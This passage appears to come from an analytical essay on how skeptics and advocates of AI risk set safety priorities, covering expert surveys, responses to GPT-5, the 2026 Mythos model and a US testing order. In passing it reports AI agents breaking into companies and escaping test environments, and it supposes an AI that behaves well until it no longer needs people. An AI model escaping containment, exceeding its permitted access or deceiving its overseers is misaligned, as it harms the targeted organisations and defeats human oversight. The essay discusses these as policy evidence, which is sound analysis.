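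The chapter on factuality and trustworthiness reports both doubt about reliability and a wish for more research. Around 60% of respondents, who had again chosen the topic themselves, disagreed that either problem would soon be solved. 73% thought research on new network designs was important for factuality, and 70% thought the same of external fact-checking tools. In another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The chapter interprets this to mean that people overrate AI, although the question did not ask whether people overrate or underrate it.

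### Field's survey of why experts disagree

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked the same 111 people whether they agreed with statements about AI capability and safety. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship program in Cambridge. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce it, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half the sample therefore agreed that researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI.

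The averages for each profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), put the two kinds of answer side by side:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
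| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods and were the most concerned, as one would expect from people who chose that career. Industry respondents doubted existing methods most and were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. More surprisingly, they were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Perhaps they were thinking of the work that makes products function. The difference may also be due to chance, because the averages appear to come from only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry.

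The 42% agreement with the second statement is hard to interpret as a measure of how often doubt leads people to give AI risk a lower priority, because the statement combines a forecast with a judgment about what the forecast implies. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 but thinks it is worth worrying about now would have to disagree, as would someone who expects it next year. Even so, at least 19% of the sample agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. One respondent wrote that neural networks would never produce AGI, but that people could certainly deploy them where they don't belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle.

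The most strongly correlated beliefs were mostly about control. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that anyone could turn it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. The statement about existing methods was not in this cluster. As in the forecasters' study, low concern went mainly with confidence that people will stay in control, and someone can have that confidence while expecting AI to become very capable.

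Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Some respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors. Of these, 15% thought people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But concern may also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read that literature. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek self-preservation and resources, accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people called the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). And after a median of 80 hours' work, the skeptics in the forecasting study could summarize the other side's arguments well but had barely changed their estimates.

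### Newer expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a three-year panel with monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), was meant to record what these groups believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. The experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed, according to a summary posted under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute later corrected its account of one question, in which panelists had predicted how the panel would judge events. The report had treated their answers as their own probabilities of those events.

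In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 from its panel's first wave in the summer of 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that it also asked when AGI would arrive, what might enable or block it, and how fast METR's time horizons would grow. The answers can show whether people who expect AGI late also expect AI to matter less, but not how much safety work those people want. If the institute also asked the panel every year how much governments should spend on AI safety, it could see whether people who change their AGI forecasts also change the amount they recommend.

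For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most for 2025–2030. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Power centralization got 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities 21.6%. Overreliance and unsafe use, the risk closest to doubt about reliability, came eighth, although experts on that risk rated its severity only 20th. Because concern is spread so widely, asking only how worried someone is will miss most of the differences between a skeptic about reliability and a risk advocate.

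### Whether one worry displaces another

Some skeptics say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. All then reported how worried they were about various risks.

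The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI's risks, cites this as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim. The survey of researchers found a similar pattern in one respect, as those who thought AGI inevitable mentioned privacy more often (5%) than those who did not (2%).

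According to the review, the experiments also don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These are scarcer than worry. A reader can become more anxious about extinction without becoming less anxious about fraud, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings on AI has to take a day from one subject to give it to another. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same choice. To test whether talk of catastrophe diverts these resources, researchers would have to compare hearings, grants and staff assignments before and after catastrophe became a prominent topic. They would also have to separate its effect from that of ChatGPT, which drew attention to every kind of AI risk at once.

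Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about the dangers of AI without changing their beliefs about its capability. A direct test of whether doubt lowers priority would give some participants good evidence that AI progress is stalling and then ask everyone how much to spend on safety. Field's survey included a distantly related test, in which respondents read one of four texts, among them a vivid scenario of near-term AGI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern whichever text respondents read, but with 87 people divided among four texts, Field could not show that any text had an effect.

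## What skeptics and risk advocates have argued and done

Surveys record what people think about AI safety but rarely why. Essays, interviews and official statements show more of the reasoning, but most come from people who like to argue in public, so they are poor evidence of how common any view is.

### "Too early"

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) repeats a remark reputedly made in 2015 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The joke contains a serious argument. Nobody in 2015 could have done anything useful about crowding on Mars, and settlers would notice it long before it hurt them. If dangerous AI is similar, people lose nothing by waiting.

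The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. AI companies do plan to build AGI. Mowshowitz (2025) noted in *GPT-5* that OpenAI mentioned progress toward AGI or superintelligence several times while presenting GPT-5. But a company can pursue a goal for decades without reaching it, so Russell's reply works better against people who think nobody is trying to build AGI than against people who think nobody will succeed soon.

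LeCun applied the argument in 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, the California bill on the most expensive AI models, saying that it rested on an illusion of existential risk. That year he also said that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". Such a long timeline is a good reason not to regulate superintelligence in detail, since nobody knows what it would look like. But the bill also covered harms such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage, and a model can help with those without matching people at most tasks.

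The Brookings essay, from July 2025, has the most explicit version of "too early". It argued that adding data and computing power to training was bringing diminishing returns, and that letting models reason for longer had helped mainly in science, mathematics, logic and coding. It saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. There was therefore "plenty of time" to work on superintelligence, and policymakers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms. (Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, is a donor to Brookings, which says donors do not influence its findings.)

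Brookings described alignment as unsolved, thought that building generally intelligent systems without solving it would be extremely risky, and wanted research on the misalignment of current models to continue. It gave superintelligence a low priority because of a forecast that now looks wrong. Little more than a year after that forecast, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading over a quarter of the company's AI research and development. By the Brookings argument, the problem therefore deserves a higher priority now than it did in 2025.

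### Competition for attention

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the field's leading researchers signed it. Four other AI researchers objected in a Noema magazine essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023).

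They assumed, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would arrive, so their case did not rely on doubt about capability. They then asked how it could exterminate people. They argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it could not survive killing them until machines ran the mines, the power plants, the factories and the shipping between them. Getting there would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

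Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. Richards and colleagues worried that rules designed for a rogue superintelligence would work badly for other problems. Limits on releasing models openly, for example, might keep a dangerous system from spreading but make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. This argument is the most persuasive part of their essay, because two laws can conflict even if, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest, worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another.

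The essay also claims that prioritizing existential risk may hinder work on known harms, but not the other way around. Limited attention alone can't explain this asymmetry, because attention given to either problem is taken from the other. The asymmetry holds only if work on present harms also makes extinction less likely. Richards and colleagues give examples of such work, saying that defenses against human scammers would help against a manipulative AI and that keeping AI out of nuclear command is wise however clever it is.

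Risk advocates can reply that some dangers would get past all of this. An AI that behaved well until it no longer needed people would give little warning at the checkpoints, and a company with a profitable automated mine might want to build more. The practical disagreement is also smaller than the essay's title suggests. Richards and colleagues support continued funding for research on existential risk, including work on detecting manipulation and on giving AI a sense of ethics. They objected to ranking extinction by AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Worldwide spending on AI safety was roughly $100 million in 2024, far below what that ranking would imply.

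### Skeptics who want more control over AI

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who explores glitches in AI systems, thinks talk of AGI is a safety problem. At AGI conferences, he feels like a visitor at another faith's service. People who raise doubts there tend to apologize and insist that they are not skeptics. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) argued that the debate needs skeptics because they ask which harms are likely.

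Salvaggio argues that if experts keep saying today's systems are six to ten years from superhuman ability, officials may conclude that the systems are already good enough for limited use in places where they aren't. He also argues that this language affects how people interpret errors. Someone who sees an error as a system failure will trust the system less, but someone who sees it as a machine's scheming may be more impressed. Salvaggio would rather discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design got ahead of its safety, because that directs attention to the company that built it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise holds that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both support the same picture of AI as supremely powerful.

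Nobody has measured how much talk of AGI adds to misplaced trust. Hospitals trusted Epic's first sepsis tool too much even though nobody presented it as a step toward superintelligence, so people can make this mistake without such talk. A warning that machines may deceive people could also make a careful manager check them more. Salvaggio's description of AI as "hopelessly stupid" became harder to defend once models started breaking into companies. His point about brittleness holds up better, since some of those models treated real targets as simulated despite clear evidence.

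The computer scientist Cal Newport drew a stronger conclusion from those break-ins. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence and that nobody knows whether it is possible. It also argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning the race to build it will care less about the damage they do on the way. Newport blames that belief for the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI took a common kind of software agent, removed restrictions, added dangerous features and ran many copies with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a highway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

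Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants outside intervention because he doesn't believe the companies building language models can reform themselves. He adds that slowing these companies would not stop AI progress in general, since many successful systems, such as those that drive cars or study proteins, have little to do with language models.

One reader objected that companies have to test agents working alone for long periods because criminals and hostile governments will run them that way regardless. The reader also pointed out that models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had escaped their test environments too, which is hard to explain by the peculiar beliefs of two companies. Newport mentions OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public as another possible motive. If competition is the main cause, companies with no interest in superintelligence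 will also cut corners, and rules would have to cover them as well. Whether the cause is competition or the two companies' beliefs, people who doubt how capable AI can become have a reason to want more oversight. Marcus has a reason too, in his argument about mediocre AI.

### When the dates slip

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of a December 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But the interviewees remained as committed to AI safety as before.

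Russell told the magazine that the case for safety work "isn't about imminence". He compared AI to a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth decades from now. He argued that nobody would suggest waiting until the year before impact to start on a defense, because we don't know how long it would take to build.

The asteroid comparison is a good answer to doubts about when advanced AI will arrive, but not to doubts about how capable AI can become. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, whereas a skeptic like LeCun doesn't think the AI we see today is the dangerous kind. Richards and colleagues had already used the same danger to argue the opposite, writing that people spend little on deflecting meteors because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

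The response to a real asteroid shows what people can do between those two extremes. In early 2025, astronomers gave 2024 YR4 about a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They pointed more telescopes at it, and within weeks they had all but ruled out a collision. The equivalent for AI is testing and forecasting, which a skeptic can support, though no test is likely to settle the matter in weeks.

Toner responded by comparing the recent delays with the longer trend. People in AI used to expect AGI to take many decades, and most now expect it to take between a few years and 20. If it were possible at any time in the next 30 years, she said, "We should have a lot of people working on this." By that standard, moving a forecast from five years to eight has almost no effect on the priority of safety work.

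Her standard also covers many self-described skeptics. Mowshowitz (2025) reported in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* that Marcus put AGI 8 to 15 years away and considered 2029 very unlikely. Mowshowitz thought this forecast was reasonable and a reason to prepare at great cost. However, a 30-year threshold can justify a government doing some work now without establishing how much, and a government should do less about a danger 29 years away than about one that may arrive next year.

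### What would change the advocates' minds

If safety work keeps the same priority when the predicted dates for AGI slip, a skeptic may reasonably ask what would lower it. In late 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* put this question to effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and funds a good deal of safety work. The author expected AI investment to collapse and feared that advocates would avoid admitting they had been wrong. They might reinterpret the evidence to fit their predictions, for instance by saying that companies had held their models back for safety reasons. Or they might keep postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done with predictions of fully self-driving Teslas. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI had moved from 2030 to 2033 within the year.

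One commenter argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade would justify the movement's current efforts, which the commenter put at a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. The doubts about current approaches in the AAAI survey did not refute this, because many researchers who chose "unlikely" might still put the chance above 10%.

That answers the challenge, since evidence that pushed the probability below 10% would lower the priority. But it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Another commenter noted that people mean very different percentages by "unlikely". If an advocate can always read such a survey as 10% or more, evidence will never cross the threshold. It would be more convincing to commit in advance, for example by promising to cut the budget if the length of tasks that AI can complete stopped growing for two years.

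A third participant said that transformative AI would become less likely, both this decade and later, if companies made their models much larger and still saw no sign of it. They also objected to treating 10% as sufficient, because money spent on AI might otherwise reduce the danger of nuclear war, and because some proposals made in the name of safety, such as an arms race with China, could themselves cause a disaster. Another commenter added that a pause would do harm if the AI it stopped would have helped medical researchers and never become dangerous.

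Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that moving the median date from 6 years away to 15 would make little difference to what people should do, but that raising the chance of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% should make a substantial difference. Presumably, lowering it from 50% to 20% should too. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people should react in much the same way to any chance of disaster between 10% and 90%, and differently outside that range.

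These rules can conflict. Someone who sees a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade and a 10% chance of disaster if it comes meets the commenter's threshold, but those odds imply a 1% chance of disaster, far below Mowshowitz's range. Nobody has yet had to keep a promise to do less, because AI progressed faster in 2026 than most forecasters expected.

### GPT-5 and the officials

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every topic, and many people expected a big step toward AGI. But the launch had technical bugs, and OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, then quickly reversed the decision. New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times all published articles on whether progress was slowing or had stopped, as Obsolete recounted in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

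METR's measurements did not support the view that progress had slowed. The 50% time horizon grew 33-fold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, from nine seconds to five minutes, and 27-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, to 2 hours 17 minutes. It therefore doubled about every 6.7 months in the first period and every 6.1 months in the second. Obsolete argued that people saw a slowdown because they compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had followed a long period with few releases.

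Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post with an endorsement by the economist Tyler Cowen, who was himself quite pleased with GPT-5. Sacks argued that the predicted "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, had not happened. Instead, he said, the leading models performed similarly, their makers kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths.

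Sacks called this a "Goldilocks" situation. He wrote that five American companies were competing hard, so no single organization held all the power. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power used for censorship. People still had to set models' objectives and check their output, so he concluded that apocalyptic predictions of job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios, in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), took his main point to be that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched.

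Sacks had good evidence for that point, but it doesn't support much else. In *AI 2027*, the runaway loop begins only after AI has become great at AI research, which the scenario placed around the end of 2025. Nobody should have expected to see the loop's effects in August. Competition between five equally good companies also doesn't prevent misuse. If all their models can break into banks, a criminal might obtain one from any of the five.

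Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz replied that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not if it meant within several years, the timescale he said matters for policy. He compared Krishnan's claim to hearing a warning of a great war in 1906 and declaring in 1911 that the danger had passed. Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

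How far should one disappointing release have moved anyone? By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{soon}\mid\text{flop})}{P(\text{not soon}\mid\text{flop})}=\frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{not soon})}\times\frac{P(\text{flop}\mid\text{soon})}{P(\text{flop}\mid\text{not soon})}$$

Suppose an official sees a 30% chance of AGI within ten years. Companies release many models, so some will disappoint even if AGI is close. Say the chance of a disappointing release is 50% if AGI is coming within ten years and 80% if it isn't. After one, the official's estimate should fall from 30% to 21%. For the estimate to fall below 1%, the disappointing release would have to be more than 42 times as likely if AGI isn't coming within ten years as if it is. Calling the forecast "proven wrong" would require evidence that strong, which a botched product launch can't provide.

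GPT-5's release probably did not prompt President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Obsolete noted that the decision came shortly after Sacks's post, but Nvidia had said in mid-July, weeks before the release, that officials had assured it of licenses. Mowshowitz, who thought the chip policy disastrous, argued more generally that officials had chosen their course months earlier and that GPT-5 was only their latest talking point.

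Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* supports Mowshowitz by showing that the administration turned away from AI safety before anyone could be disappointed by GPT-5. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results before release. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June, the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

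### Mythos and the return of testing

The policy continued into 2026. In January, Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reported Sacks's view that pessimism about AI could make the United States lose its lead. On 20 March, the White House published a legislative framework meant to give American companies largely free rein. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

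The government reacted quickly, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Within three days the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the administration had been trying since February to stop federal agencies from using the company's products.

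Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, said that with Anthropic one always had to ask whether a warning was part of a "Chicken Little routine". This time he thought it was "more on the real side", as Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. He reasoned that models that write better code also find more bugs, and can combine several of them into an attack. He didn't have to change his mind about AGI to accept this, because he had doubted a runaway superintelligence and Mythos was evidence about hacking.

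By May the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, said this revived an idea that Trump's officials had once mocked. Critics feared that the administration would use reviews to punish models it considered "woke" or to extract favors from companies.

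On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers of the most advanced AI models to give the government up to 30 days to examine them before release. The National Security Agency will run classified tests. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described the order as a sharp change of direction. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

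The order was also a compromise. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, as Greenberg Traurig noted in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The administration still opposed state rules. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

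Officials finalized the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what companies had agreed to do.

### What the doubt cost

Trump signed his own order more than 16 months after revoking Biden's. During that time, the government gave up an early look at new models and a chance to build the staff and tests it later wanted. About two weeks after the Mythos announcement, the country's main civilian cybersecurity agency still had no access to the model.

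Officials took about four months after Mythos to finish a voluntary framework. If they had started when GPT-5 came out and worked at the same pace, they would have finished around December 2025, four months before Mythos. They might well have worked more slowly without the pressure of an alarming model.

Nobody knows how much difference those months made. Anthropic restricted Mythos on its own initiative, so no known disaster followed from the missing review. If a less cautious company had released a similar model to everyone, the same policy could have done great harm. The policy also spared companies some paperwork and delay, a benefit that is just as hard to measure. Even the new framework might not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing. It concerns access before release, and a company can lose control of a model before it plans to release it.

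The change of course can't be credited to Mythos alone either. Polls showed that only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, and many blamed data centers for rising energy costs. GZERO Media also suggested that the White House became friendlier to Anthropic because it wanted to use the model. With only one case, and all these pressures present at once, we can't tell how much the government's beliefs about capability mattered.

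Sacks's case suggests that views about AI capability mattered less than his post implied. In April he accepted that the new hacking abilities were real. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that in August he was still arguing against safety regulation and accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale but wants the government to step in, while Sacks took a model's dangers seriously but opposed a licensing office. Both positions rested partly on whether they thought companies or officials were more likely to abuse their power, a question that a more capable model would not settle.

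## Safety work that both sides support, and where they conflict

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on what people from opposite ends of the debate agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and with Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic. It lists eleven points of agreement, five about what will probably happen this decade and six about what to do.

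### How opponents came to agree

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen looked there for questions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

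Carlini, who had wanted the two camps to cooperate for some time, ranks the risks of AI in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) by how capable models must be to cause them. Mass phishing needs models hardly better than those of early 2025, mass unemployment needs much better ones, and extinction needs better ones still. People who disagree about how capable models will become can still work together on the risks they both expect. In 2019, Carlini went to a dinner about OpenAI's GPT-2 to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but Carlini now thinks that was only because it was incompetent, and that the people who worried were right about later models.

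The essay forecast, with all its authors agreeing, that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year later, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the forecast was wrong at least about mathematics. The authors also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, and that forecast may still hold.

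The policy points depend much less on forecasts. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and want more research on it, including on how to read a model's reasoning, examine its internal workings and supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems run data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on their own. They want independent auditors to test the most advanced models during and after training. They also want stronger whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside researchers and more technical experts in government.

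Both sides support alignment research, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but expect other controls, such as limits on what a system may do without approval, to provide much of the protection. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but they expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential. Both sides would therefore fund the same alignment laboratory today, but they might disagree about doubling its budget.

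They also disagree about what the ban on autonomous control is for. *AI 2027* takes the more worried view of AI, yet it accepts that handing important decisions to AI may eventually make sense, once someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of human work.

Two of the policy points involve concessions, one from each side. The *AI 2027* authors agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits and shows people where AI fails. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it, although they doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

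Both sides support ordinary controls for now, but they may disagree about how long those controls will be enough. The *AI 2027* team calls AI a normal technology only until "strong AGI", which it describes as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. In late 2025 the team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Some members now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, so they may think ordinary controls will work for only a few more years, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on them for decades.

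### Resilience, and the policies that could backfire

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on one forecast and should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the forecast is wrong. They sort policies for resilience into four groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of "no regret" policies, which they expect to help whatever happens. The first protects society in general, for example by supporting a free press and fair labor markets. The second builds the knowledge and institutions that other defenses need, through research on risks, transparency rules, expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI. The third provides more direct protection, such as early warning systems, defenses against known threats, reports of harmful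 incidents and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. These policies can still be expensive. A newspaper subsidy may do good in every future but be a poor use of money that could have gone to hospital cybersecurity.

The fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. It includes promoting competition, releasing powerful models openly, making AI widely available for defense, and having several regulators instead of one. If twenty companies and thousands of volunteers can run a powerful model, no single owner can dictate how it is used and outsiders can look for its faults, but nobody can shut down every copy if the model proves dangerous.

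Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course. Some of these policies are easier to change than others, since a legislature can merge two regulators but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. However, releasing today's model doesn't commit anyone to releasing the next one, so what matters is being able to recognize a dangerous model before its release, which requires the auditors and government experts discussed in the joint essay.

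The boundary between the third and fourth groups is also not entirely clear. Helping hospitals adopt AI for defense belongs to the third, while making it widely available for that purpose belongs to the fourth. The two differ mainly in scale and in whether defenders get a monitored service or a copy of the model.

### Who should be able to get powerful AI

Nonproliferation would limit how many people, companies and countries can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as licenses, chip export controls and bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise between nonproliferation and resilience will work, because nonproliferation would restrict the open models that resilience would encourage.

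The case for nonproliferation rests on harm that nobody can undo. If each of $n$ organizations with a superintelligence has an independent chance $c$ of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1-(1-c)^n$$

With $c$ at 2%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for five organizations and 64% for fifty. If one failure is enough to end human control, having fewer owners is safer. Governments can also watch five organizations more easily than fifty.

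The comparison changes if society can recover from a failure. If all banks use the same model, and it has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 10% chance that all the banks are vulnerable at once. If they are spread across five models, each with an independent 10% chance of a flaw, that chance falls to one in 100,000, although at least one bank is more likely to be vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers shared the same weaknesses. They also worry about what a few owners would do with their power, a danger that the formula leaves out.

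They also have practical objections. The knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and training costs keep falling, so the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller groups. Restrictions on models also do little to prevent misuse when the purpose of a request isn't clear from its text. Someone who asks for a persuasive email could be using it for marketing or for phishing. Filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop phishing whether or not AI wrote the email.

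In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its emerging cyber and biological dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that slow adoption by organizations doesn't hold back attackers, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, but they disagreed with him about the remedy.

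Kapoor and Narayanan consider government action more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. By this standard, voluntary tests before release are fairly mild. Kapoor and Narayanan also call chip export controls modest, though not very effective at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To limit that spread more effectively, a government would have to restrict open models, and then perhaps published research and the movement of researchers.

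Their main comparison is with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equally good bottleneck, though advanced chips come closest. Their other comparison is with encryption. The US government once tried to keep it from spreading by controlling exports and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

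A risk advocate can reply that even a few months' delay is valuable, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run. How much it helps depends on how quickly defenders can fix their systems. If a software company needs six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and restrictions keep the model from attackers for four months, the company is exposed for two months instead of six. A rural hospital that needs three years is exposed for 32 months instead of 36. Restrictions therefore do the most for organizations that already have good defenses. The hospital would benefit more from money to speed up its repairs than from another month's delay.

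Some researchers concerned about very advanced AI also want more of this work. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, a rule that covers every model above a fixed level would eventually apply to small firms and perhaps individuals. Limiting the rule to the few leading models might keep it workable, but formerly leading models would then spread freely, and society would need to be ready for them.

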